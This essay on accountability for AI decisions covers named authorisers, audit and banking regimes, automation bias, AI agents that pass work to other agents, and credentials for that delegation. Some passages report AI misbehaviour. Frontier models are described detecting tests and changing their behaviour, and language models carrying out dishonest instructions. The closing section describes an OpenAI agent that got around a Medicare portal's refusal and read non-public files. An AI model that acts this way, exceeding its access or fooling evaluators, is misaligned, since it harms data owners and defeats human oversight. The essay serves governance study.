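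In October 2026 the two regulators proposed a second set of reforms. These would abolish the certification of junior staff, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026). Firms could also fill some senior posts, such as head of internal audit, by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for its approval. People in those posts would keep the duty of responsibility. Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports an official estimate that compliance costs of £434.5 million a year would fall by about 53%. The changes depend on a bill introduced in May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). Travers Smith expects them to take effect in the second half of 2027 (*FCA SMCR Review*, 2026).

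Some lawyers have warned that notification could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. Firms would also no longer send the regulator revised statements of responsibilities, though they would still have to keep them up to date. This smaller change may matter more to anyone trying to trace a decision, because after a failure the only current record of who was responsible would be held by a firm that might wish it named someone else. The regulators could prevent this with little effort by continuing to collect a dated copy.

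### Executives who certify accounts

After the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed amid accounting fraud, the US Congress wanted to stop chief executives from pleading ignorance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They confirm that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, and confirm that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors about any serious weakness. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if she does it wilfully.

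The certificate's main advantage over an ordinary signature is its detail. An executive who has certified that she evaluated the controls cannot easily say later that they were somebody else's job. A similar certificate might have required the old director to confirm that he had read the test reports and knew which component failures had not been tested, so he would have had to ask the engineers.

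Because executives certify only "to their knowledge", they can defend a false certificate by saying they did not know it was false. The first chief executive tried for false certification under the Act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge fraud, but the jury accepted that Scrushy might not have known and acquitted him in 2005. Many executives also ask their subordinates to sign similar certificates first. This can alert the executive to problems, or it can just provide other people to blame.

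### Officials who object

A certificate works only if the person who signs it is willing to take responsibility for the decision. The British civil service has a procedure for officials who object to a decision. The most senior civil servant in a department is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. If the accounting officer considers a minister's spending plan improper, unworkable or poor value, she must explain her objection and ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. Once she has the order, she carries out the decision, but the minister answers for it. She sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, who normally passes them to a parliamentary committee.

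In 1991 Tim Lankester, the official in charge of Britain's overseas aid, objected to helping pay for the Pergau dam in Malaysia because it was an expensive way to produce electricity. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, ordered him in writing to go ahead. In 1994 the High Court ruled that the aid was unlawful. No inquiry was needed into whether officials had missed the problem, because the file contained Lankester's objection and Hurd's order.

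This procedure would suit AI authorisations. If the agency's board had pressed the old director to connect the system before winter, he could have written down his doubts and asked the board to order it. The board would then have reconsidered, or the families would have known whom to ask. But an official who objects has to go on working with the minister she has embarrassed, so she may keep quiet about a moderate risk. The existing tests also concern public money, so a cheap, lawful but dangerous system could pass them all. A version for AI would need to let officials object that the risk to other people is too high.

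### Evidence from auditing

All these schemes assume that people behave differently when their names are attached to a decision. The best evidence on this comes from auditing. In several countries, the public used to see only the name of the accounting firm that checked a company's accounts, and not the name of the audit partner who led the work. Researchers can compare audits from before and after the rules changed to make the partner's name public.

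British audit partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, measured how audits of British companies changed from the year before the requirement to the year after, and compared this with the change at similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. Audit quality generally improved, and audit fees rose significantly.

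Quality is hard to observe, so such studies use indirect measures. One is the size of a company's discretionary accruals, the part of its profit that depends on accounting estimates and that a statistical model of its business cannot explain. Large discretionary accruals can mean that managers have manipulated the figures. In a sample of 2,104 observations, Carcello and Li found that this measure fell by 0.041 in Britain relative to the comparison companies.

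American regulators also wanted partners to sign, arguing in 2009 that "the act of signing itself" would make them feel more accountable, as it was supposed to for executives under Sarbanes-Oxley. The accounting firms replied that partners already risked lawsuits, official penalties and damage to their reputations. After six years of argument, the regulators compromised. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name, but since 31 January 2017 firms have had to name the partner in a separate form, which they can file up to 35 days after the audit report becomes public.

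Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees both rose significantly in the first year of this rule. But a comparison of one year with the next can't separate the rule's effect from everything else that changed.

Li and three new co-authors also found some improvement when they simply compared the two years (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019, *What's in a Name?*). They then compared the newly covered companies with two groups that the rule should not have affected. Companies in the first group had already identified their audit partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and posted a recording online. Those in the second had received their audit reports just before the rule began. If naming made partners more careful, audits should have improved more at the newly covered companies than in either group. On eight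 of nine measures of quality, they found no significant difference. The exception was that the newly covered companies became quicker to report bad news than good news. Fees at these companies rose by about 4% relative to the first group, but not relative to the second.

The study may have been too small to detect a small effect. For discretionary accruals, though, the 95% confidence interval in the first comparison ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, so any improvement in the United States was probably less than half as large as the British estimate.

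### Evidence from family doctors and banks

In April 2014 the National Health Service in England required general practices to give every patient aged 75 or over a named accountable doctor, partly so that older people would see the same doctor more often. Barker, Lloyd and Steventon, in *Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners* (2016), used the age limit to study the policy's effect, a method called regression discontinuity. Patients just over 75 are much like patients just under 75, so a sudden jump in their care at that age would probably be due to the policy.

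The study covered 255,469 patients at 200 practices. The share with a named doctor rose from 3.5% just below the age limit to 79.8% just above it. Barker and colleagues measured the proportion of each patient's appointments that were with the doctor that patient saw most. The estimated effect of having a named doctor on this proportion over nine months was 0.00 (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.02).

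The Department of Health objected that nine months was too short to see the benefits (Pulse, 2016). Tammes, Payne and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care*, later compared the two years before the policy with the two years after it. On a scale from 0 to 1, continuity fell from 0.434 to 0.403 among patients over 74 and from 0.422 to 0.397 among younger patients, and the two declines did not differ significantly. Emergency admissions rose more in the older group, although that may only reflect their age.

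The official evaluation of the Senior Managers Regime is much more favourable but is much weaker evidence. In a 2020 survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority that the regime had changed behaviour for the better. Firms are probably reluctant to tell their regulator that its policy has failed, and the authority itself advised caution for this reason. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* adds that the survey covered less than a tenth of the firms the authority regulates. An independent survey of bank staff is more persuasive. The share who believed that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But there was no comparison group, and the survey included a wider range of staff over time.

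In about four and a half years, firms told the Financial Conduct Authority of only 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, among roughly 7,850 senior posts. Over a similar period the regulator opened 34 investigations under the regime and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. These low numbers may mean that managers had become more careful, or that firms and the regulator were not looking very hard for breaches.

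### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation may be how much the named person already had to lose. Investors sue readily in the United States, and one more mention of audit partners' names may have added little to the risk they already faced. In Britain, where Cunningham and colleagues note that investors can't bring class actions, a signature could have made more difference.

Signing a report may also affect people more than being named on a form, as an American investors' group argued when regulators dropped the signature. The Dutch experience counts against this. Audit partners in the Netherlands also had to start signing their own names, and Blay and colleagues (2014), in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, detected no substantial change in audit quality. Their comparison group was British companies in a period before British partners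 had to sign.

The British result might partly be due to timing, because the rule began during a financial crisis, when auditors had good reason to be stricter whether or not they signed. The comparison with American and European companies corrects for this only if the crisis affected them in the same way as British companies.

Under the named-doctor policy, practices had to tell patients who their named doctor was and enter a code in each patient's records. But the policy didn't change how receptionists booked appointments, and patients didn't have to see that doctor. Named doctors gained a title but no new way to provide continuous care. An audit partner, by contrast, can order her team to do more checks.

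Naming may also affect who takes on which work. Deng, Kim and Ye (2019), in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, built a mathematical model in which publishing partners' names can distort how partners are matched to clients, which could harm audit quality even if each partner tries harder. A similar problem could arise with AI if the most capable officials avoided posts that required them to approve risky systems.

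The studies suggest that publishing a name does little by itself to change conduct. It may do more if the named person can alter the work and wasn't already exposed to blame. The studies therefore give only modest support to the fourth premise of the argument for named authorisation, that people decide more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions.

Naming a person may have a larger or smaller effect on AI decisions than it had in medicine and auditing. It could have a larger effect because an authoriser can refuse a system, which gives her more influence over the result than most named doctors had. It could have a smaller one because audit partners repeat the same task every year and soon hear about their mistakes, while the director of an electricity agency might approve one switching system in his career and learn nothing about its worst fault for six years. The audit studies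 also measure averages across thousands of companies in the first year of a rule, so they can't show whether naming prevents a rare disaster. Senior managers in banks are the closest match, since they take large decisions about technology, but nobody has tested their regime with a proper comparison group.

None of these studies measured whether naming helps people who are harmed get an explanation, which is the other benefit claimed for it. The costs seem bearable, if a 4% rise in audit fees is a fair indication.

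### Naming an organisation and an office-holder

An authorisation should name both an organisation and the holder of a particular office within it. The organisation should keep the records, pay compensation and give an explanation to anyone entitled to one who asks. The office-holder should decide whether to accept the risk and write down why. TSB's regulators similarly held both the bank and its chief information officer responsible, fining the bank a large sum for its failures and him a smaller sum for his.

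If the form named only the organisation, two of the three members of the safety committee could say they had voted against one of the technical findings. If it named only an individual, the agency might present the blackout as one man's mistake, and the families could sue him for money he doesn't have. If it named only an office, investigators would have to search old staff lists to find out who held it, so the form needs the person's name as well as the title.

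If the form names both the agency and the director, each could blame the other. The agency might say that the director accepted the risk, and the director might say that the agency gave him bad evidence. Both could be right, and the form should make it possible to check by stating which evidence the agency supplied, which risks the director accepted, and whether he asked for anything he didn't get. If the board overruled him, the form should include its written order, and the board members should answer for the decision in his place.

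The two duties also last for different lengths of time. The agency's duty to explain should pass to whatever body takes over the network, and the new director should take over supervising the system, with a proper handover. The old director should have to answer questions about his reasons even after he retires, if he is able.

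## When the named person has no real control

Even when an authorisation form names the right people, the blame can fall on someone else. The night operator was in the control room during the blackout. Investigators will ask her why she didn't step in, though she may have had only a minute or two to notice that anything was wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators can play a similar role when an automated system fails. They take the moral and legal blame although they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology's reputation.

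Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup water could not get in because a worker had left some valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

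Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission described deeper problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that attention to their mistakes hid other people's. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down, and designers had built a control room that misled the operators.

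Pilots are in a similar position. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that software controls a modern aircraft for most of its flight, but American regulations make the pilots responsible for its operation throughout.

A person in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, but federal investigators also criticised the company for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine usually works without their help.

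The night operator's presence may even have made the old director more willing to sign, since he could tell himself that someone would always be watching. An authoriser can also end up in a crumple zone. If the board gives a director two thousand pages of test results on a Thursday and expects her signature on Friday, the board will have made the decision even though the form names her.

### Tracking and tracing

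Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for what these operators lack. Many governments liked it, but few explained what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to turn it into something engineers could design for.

A person can be "in the loop" without controlling the system. She may influence only an unimportant part of the process, or her whole job may be to press a button when a light comes on. Even if she can change the outcome, she may not understand what the system can do, or may be unable to think clearly in the seconds available.

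Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a philosophical theory of when people control their own actions. According to that theory, a man acting out of a severe phobia lacks the right sort of control, even though his own mind causes the action, because he would do the same thing however good the reasons against it. Similarly, they hold that a system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They call this tracking.

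Tracking concerns what the system would do if things were different, so a good record doesn't establish it. One image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The electricity agency's system had much the same fault. For six years it was responding to one type of sensor, though it seemed to respond to the condition of the lines. When the ice changed the condition of a line and the sensor didn't report it, the system carried on as before.

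A system can track the reasons of its designers, or of the legislators who set its rules, instead of its operator's. It may be right for the system to ignore an operator who wants to do something reckless. People can also disagree about which reasons matter. Tracking makes a system controllable, but someone could still use it for bad ends.

The other condition, tracing, explains how someone can be responsible for an outcome she could not control when it occurred. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. For an automated system, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require more than a traceable signature. They require that at least one person who designed or used the system could understand both what it might do and why others might rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

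Nobody at the electricity agency clearly met this condition. The engineer understood the sensor setting and the director understood what a blackout would do to households, but nobody connected the two.

Tracing also gives users a duty to check. A pilot should find out before take-off whether the aircraft's systems will let her do what she may need to do, or have someone check for her. She relies on engineers and inspectors for much of this, so responsibility may pass back to them if they fail her. Designers must make the check possible. By this standard, the night operator should have asked how she would recognise a false reading, and the agency should have been able to tell her.

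The two conditions do not specify how reliably a system must respond to the facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that the threshold should be reasonable for the purpose, and setting it is part of an authoriser's job.

### Over-reliance on automation

A reviewer with enough time and a working override may still fail to use them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The paper looks for causes in the user, the design of the system and the habits of the organisation.

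In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured this bias with 80 students. In a simple flight simulation, the students had to keep a target centred, watch four gauges and press a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act. Across 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

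| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six that the aid failed to mention | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although they could see an instrument that contradicted each one. Only one student resisted all six. The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. When Skitka asked how often it was right, they guessed about 82%, but the true figure was 94%.

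The students with the aid nevertheless did better overall, so removing it would have caused more mistakes than it prevented. This makes over-reliance hard to deal with, because an organisation that looks at average performance will see an improvement and may not notice that its staff have stopped catching the failures that the machine misses. Average performance is the wrong measure if those failures are the ones that kill people.

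The aid was primitive by current standards, and a modern AI system would make far fewer mistakes in such a game. But that could make its users less watchful, because seeing an error every few minutes gives people some reason to stay alert. The night operator had gone six years without seeing one.

### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

Naming people might correct the bias if they check the machine more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000 with a similar simulation. Participants who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds than the others. Being accountable for other parts of the task did not have this effect, so it matters whether an insurance reviewer expects to explain her accuracy or her speed.

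*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots in a flight simulator and made some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable made fewer errors, whichever group they were in, but this may be because conscientious people are more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

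One explanation is that pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so a researcher's instructions add little. This would fit the studies of naming in auditing, where publishing a name seemed to have the least effect on people already exposed to blame. The experiments are also limited because they gave everyone a reliable instrument and time to check it, and accountability cannot help a reviewer who has neither.

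These experiments also did not test whether expecting an inquiry years later has the same effect as expecting questions at the end of an afternoon.

### Oversight rules

Many laws nonetheless treat a human reviewer as a safeguard. In 2022 Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people were mostly unable to provide that oversight. He also thought the policies could do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to the staff who used them.

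Green wanted an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and to produce evidence that any human oversight it relied on would work. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. He proposed this, rather than better training for reviewers, as the main remedy. His proposal is close to named authorisation, but it usefully requires the agency to justify the human safeguard as well as the software.

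*Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence* (Jauhiainen, 2025), a bachelor's thesis on the EU's AI Act, repeats Green's warning about false security but is more hopeful. Drawing on earlier research, it argues that organisations can make oversight effective by holding overseers accountable. The mixed results with students and pilots suggest that this will work only where overseers can also find out that the system is wrong and act on it. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* lists what overseers often lack, including information, expertise, time and their own institution's support.

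### The nH Predict lawsuit

Health insurance disputes show what is at stake when it is unclear whether people or software made a decision. In November 2023 the estates of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need nursing-facility care after leaving hospital.

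The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care that elderly patients still needed. They say the company told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who didn't. They also allege that patients who appealed against a refusal won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

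UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the software helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and that doctors decide what the insurer will cover under the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The company had stated in its insurance documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so a court could consider whether it had kept that promise. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and decides only whether the law could give them a remedy. The ruling therefore did not establish that the software had replaced the doctors, or that any particular refusal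 was wrong.

Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it is weak evidence about the patients who did not appeal. At an appeal rate of 0.2%, 20 of every 10,000 refused patients would appeal, and at least 18 would win. Many of the other 9,980 may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal. To learn its real error rate, an insurer would have to examine a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

If the allegation about the 1% target is true, the employees were in a moral crumple zone. A patient's family could find out who had handled the case, but that employee would have had almost no freedom to depart from the prediction, so the family would need to question whoever set the target.

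### Approving a goal without saying how

Someone who sets a goal for a machine can get it to do things she would be ashamed to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine and chose a general goal for it, on a scale from accuracy to profit, so they could cheat without telling it to lie. Only 12% to 16% of them were honest.

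Köbis and colleagues also found that large language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, so this result is best read as describing the models tested at the time. The result about the people who gave the instructions depends less on the model.

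These experiments involved small sums, and nobody had to defend a decision in public, so they can't show that executives behave the same way. But they do suggest that an authorisation should state what the system must not do to reach its goal. An authoriser who approves software to "reduce unnecessary days in care" can later claim that she never wanted it to refuse necessary care. That claim is harder to make if she has had to write down how many wrongful refusals she will accept.

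### Ten thousand requests a day

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a day and promises that a qualified person will review each one. If a proper review takes 15 minutes and a reviewer spends seven hours a day on reviews, she can handle 28 a day. The insurer therefore needs about 357 reviewers, plus more to cover holidays and illness.

If the insurer employs 20 reviewers, each has 500 cases a day and about 50 seconds per case. The insurer can still truthfully say that a human approved every decision. The reviewers' names will be on the files, but in 50 seconds a reviewer can do little more than read the software's recommendation and agree with it.

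The insurer could instead review fewer cases and review them properly. Examining a random 5% of requests, or 500 a day, would take just under 18 people, so 20 reviewers could do it. If the software decides 1% of requests wrongly, it makes 100 wrong decisions a day, and the sample will contain about five of them. The review would not help the other 95 patients. But after a month the insurer would have a fairly good estimate of how often the software fails, which it could not get from 10,000 hurried approvals.

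A senior medical officer could instead authorise limits on what the software may do alone, such as letting it approve requests but never refuse one. If the software would have refused 8% of requests, people have to review 800 cases a day, and the insurer needs about 29 reviewers. The software will sometimes approve care that a patient doesn't need, but that costs the insurer money, whereas a wrongful refusal can leave someone without treatment.

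| Arrangement | Proper reviews per day | Reviewers needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every request | 10,000 | About 357 | Cost, and pressure to hurry |
| Review a random 5% | 500 | About 18 | Most wrong decisions stand |
| Review every proposed refusal | 800 | About 29 | Wrongful approvals stand, and reviewers may copy the software |

Limits are the better basis for authorisation, because a person can weigh them once, with time and evidence, and explain them afterwards. Approving them is a standing authorisation, so the medical officer should answer for the errors the limits allow. The reviewers should answer for how they handled the cases they saw. Patients whose care is at stake still need someone to look at circumstances no general rule can anticipate, and the limit on refusals gives them that. The insurer should also keep a smaller random sample, or it won't know whether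 the limits still suit the software after an update.

Over-reliance on the software remains a problem in the 800 reviews. If reviewers accepted wrongful refusals as often as Skitka's students followed wrong instructions, they would catch only about a third of those refusals. The insurer could ask reviewers to reach their own view before they see the software's. It could also add test cases with known answers, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays to test staff. Approving a planted error harms nobody, and the insurer can use such mistakes to judge whether the review works.

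People who use AI agents seem to move towards general limits on their own. In February 2026 Anthropic published figures on Claude Code, its software-writing agent, which can ask for approval before it acts or run without asking. New users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose above 40% among people who had used it for hundreds of sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to supervise the agent instead of approving each step. Some had probably learned when they could trust it, and others may have got tired of clicking. The figures don't show how much each reason contributed, and they come from a company that sells the agent.

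For most programming this is a sensible trade-off, because the user can undo a mistake. It is riskier when the agent can delete the only copy of something. A user who has approved three hundred harmless requests is likely to approve the next one too, so it would be safer to prevent the agent from making such deletions than to rely on her to notice a harmful request.

### Authorising what nobody can evaluate

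Setting limits requires knowing something about the system. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that all oversight assumes overseers can evaluate what they oversee, and that this assumption weakens as AI becomes more capable. He compares six arrangements for governing AI, ranging from a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend to frontier models. The program's maker keeps its method secret, but a competent statistician could assess the method if a court forced the company to disclose it. Some frontier models can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, a problem that full access to their internal data does not solve.

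Medical devices fall in between. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, mostly for reading medical images. Rost rates accountability for these devices as strong because reviewers can still assess most of these narrow systems and the agency can recall a device that fails. His ratings are one person's judgement, and he admits that six cases can't show whether oversight of frontier models is weak because the models are so capable or because the companies' promises are voluntary.

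Taken strictly, Rost's assumption would rule out much ordinary regulation. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. They could approve an anaesthetic responsibly because they could evaluate the evidence of its effects on patients. Similarly, an authoriser does not have to follow an AI system's reasoning if she can judge the tests and knows what they leave out.

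A long period without failures is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that a serious failure has the same small probability *p* every night, independently of other nights. The probability of *n* nights without one is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Over a year, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.8%, or about three failures a year. The agency's successful year of tests therefore ruled out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about three a year. To rule out a rate above one failure in ten years with the same confidence, it would have needed about 30 years without a failure.

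The agency could not wait that long, so it needed to test the system with failed components, which it never did. Independent testers are useful here because they do not share the builders' assumptions. The engineer who trusted one type of sensor was unlikely to think of disconnecting it, but an outsider working through a list of components would eventually have done so. The testers could also have given the night operator simulated faults without warning. If she had caught 12 out of 20, the director would have known not to rely on her as a safeguard.

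Outside testing helps less with a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The calculation about failure-free nights assumes that test nights are like other nights, and with such a system they may not be. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they can't be sure that the system won't recognise them. An authoriser who has only test results therefore doesn't know how the system would behave in use.

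The named person can still refuse, or can approve a use whose safety does not depend on the system working correctly. The electricity agency could have fitted each line with a simple device that cuts the current when the load gets too high, whatever the software does. The director would then have needed to understand the device and how many homes would lose power when it cut the current, and an engineer could have explained both to him in an afternoon.

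## Tracing an AI agent's action to the body that allowed it

One director approved the switching system in the electricity case, which did one job. An AI agent may do many jobs for many people and pass parts of the work to other agents. When it causes harm, investigators must trace the action back to whoever allowed it, and they may have only an order form or a line in a server log to start from.

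### One purchase

Suppose the electricity agency lets AI agents buy spare parts. In January the head of purchasing signs a standing authorisation that allows agents working for maintenance staff to order parts from approved suppliers until the end of June, up to £20,000 an order and £100,000 a month in total. In March a maintenance engineer tells an agent to buy 40 replacement sensors for less than £15,000. Her agent gets another agent to search the suppliers' catalogues, accepts its recommendation and places an order for £14,200. The sensors freeze the following winter.

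To get from the frozen sensors to the head of purchasing, an investigator needs a record of every step.

| | Standing authorisation | Engineer's instruction | Task for the catalogue agent | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised by | Head of purchasing | Engineer | Purchasing agent, for the engineer | Purchasing agent, for the engineer |
| Purpose | Spare parts for maintenance | Replace 40 outdoor sensors | Find suitable sensors | Replace 40 outdoor sensors |
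| Limits | Approved suppliers, £20,000 an order, £100,000 a month | £15,000 | Reading catalogues only | One order for £14,200 |
| Expiry | 30 June | End of the week | One hour | On payment |
| Model version | Versions the agency has tested | Version running the purchasing agent | Version running the catalogue agent | Version running the purchasing agent |
| Action taken | Approval signed | Task given | Sensor recommended | Sensors ordered, with time and receipt |

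Each record should also point to the one before it. Otherwise the investigator might find both the order and the standing authorisation without being able to show that the authorisation covered the order. The model version matters because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the agency may have tested only the old one. *AICID* (2026), a proposal for labelling AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, asks for the model's version and the name of its human operator.

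Each step may narrow the authority but shouldn't widen it. The engineer can't give her agent a limit above £20,000, and the catalogue agent must not gain the power to spend money just because an agent with that power gave it a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of research on the problem, describes credentials that cryptographically prevent an agent from adding to the authority it passes on.

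A limit on total spending is harder to enforce. Suppose agents have already spent £82,000 of the agency's £100,000 monthly limit when two of them each try to place an order for £14,200. Each checks the total, finds £18,000 left and goes ahead, taking the agency's spending to £110,400. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by reserving the money before it issues a single-use credential. It also checks an agent's authority against the same official record that governs the organisation's human staff.

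Withdrawing authority is more complicated when agents share helpers. If the engineer leaves and the agency cancels her instructions, the catalogue agent may still be working for the vehicle depot. Under a scheme called VERA, which the survey covers, a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. This is sensible for the depot, but someone who withdraws an approval can't assume the agent has stopped.

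### Identifiers and credentials

Investigators also need to know which agent acted. The model's name isn't enough, because thousands of people may be using the model at once, and it can behave differently for each of them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an identifier for each *instance*, which is roughly one user's session with a system. The identifier would contain or link to information such as a description of the system, its past incidents, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that it created.

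In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make fraudulent phone calls, and the agent creates several others to make them. The telephone company keeps each call's identifier, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. A user could break these links by copying the text of one session into another by hand, or by running a model on his own computer without an identifier. The telephone company could then refuse access to agents without identifiers. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, in settings where agents could have a large effect, such as financial transactions.

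An identifier shows which agent acted, but not whether anyone allowed it to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding proof of permission by extending the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital token identifies the user and another describes the agent. The user then signs a third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do. It should also include an expiry date or a way to check whether the user has withdrawn permission. A supplier, for example, can check the tokens before accepting an agent's order.

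The limits have to be precise enough for ordinary software to enforce. An instruction to "buy what the substations need" leaves the agent to decide what they need, and a malicious web page might trick it into interpreting the instruction too broadly. South and colleagues propose having an AI system turn such instructions into exact rules, such as a list of permitted suppliers, for the user to check. They acknowledge that the user may miss an error in the translation.

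### What a signature proves

The signature on a delegation token is a number that software calculates from the token's text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if someone has changed even one digit of the spending limit. A successful check therefore shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text.

It doesn't prove that the engineer was that person, because a thief could have copied her key. It also doesn't prove that she had read the text, that the agency had given her the power she was passing on, or that the agent kept to the limits. Chan and colleagues also point out that verifiable information can be wrong. They note that by April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. A signed link to that document would have passed every check and led investigators to an out-of-date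 description.

A signed limit can still help settle disputes. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, can hold an organisation to a deal its agent had no authority to make, if the other side reasonably believed otherwise. South and colleagues think credentials would reduce the need to rely on appearances. If the purchasing agent had ordered 400 sensors, a supplier that could have checked the £15,000 limit would have a weaker claim to the money.

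### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending on medicine. The deputy prime minister said the portal refused the agent certain information and the agent got around the refusal (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The agent read some files that were not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

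| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency takes the portal offline |
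| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

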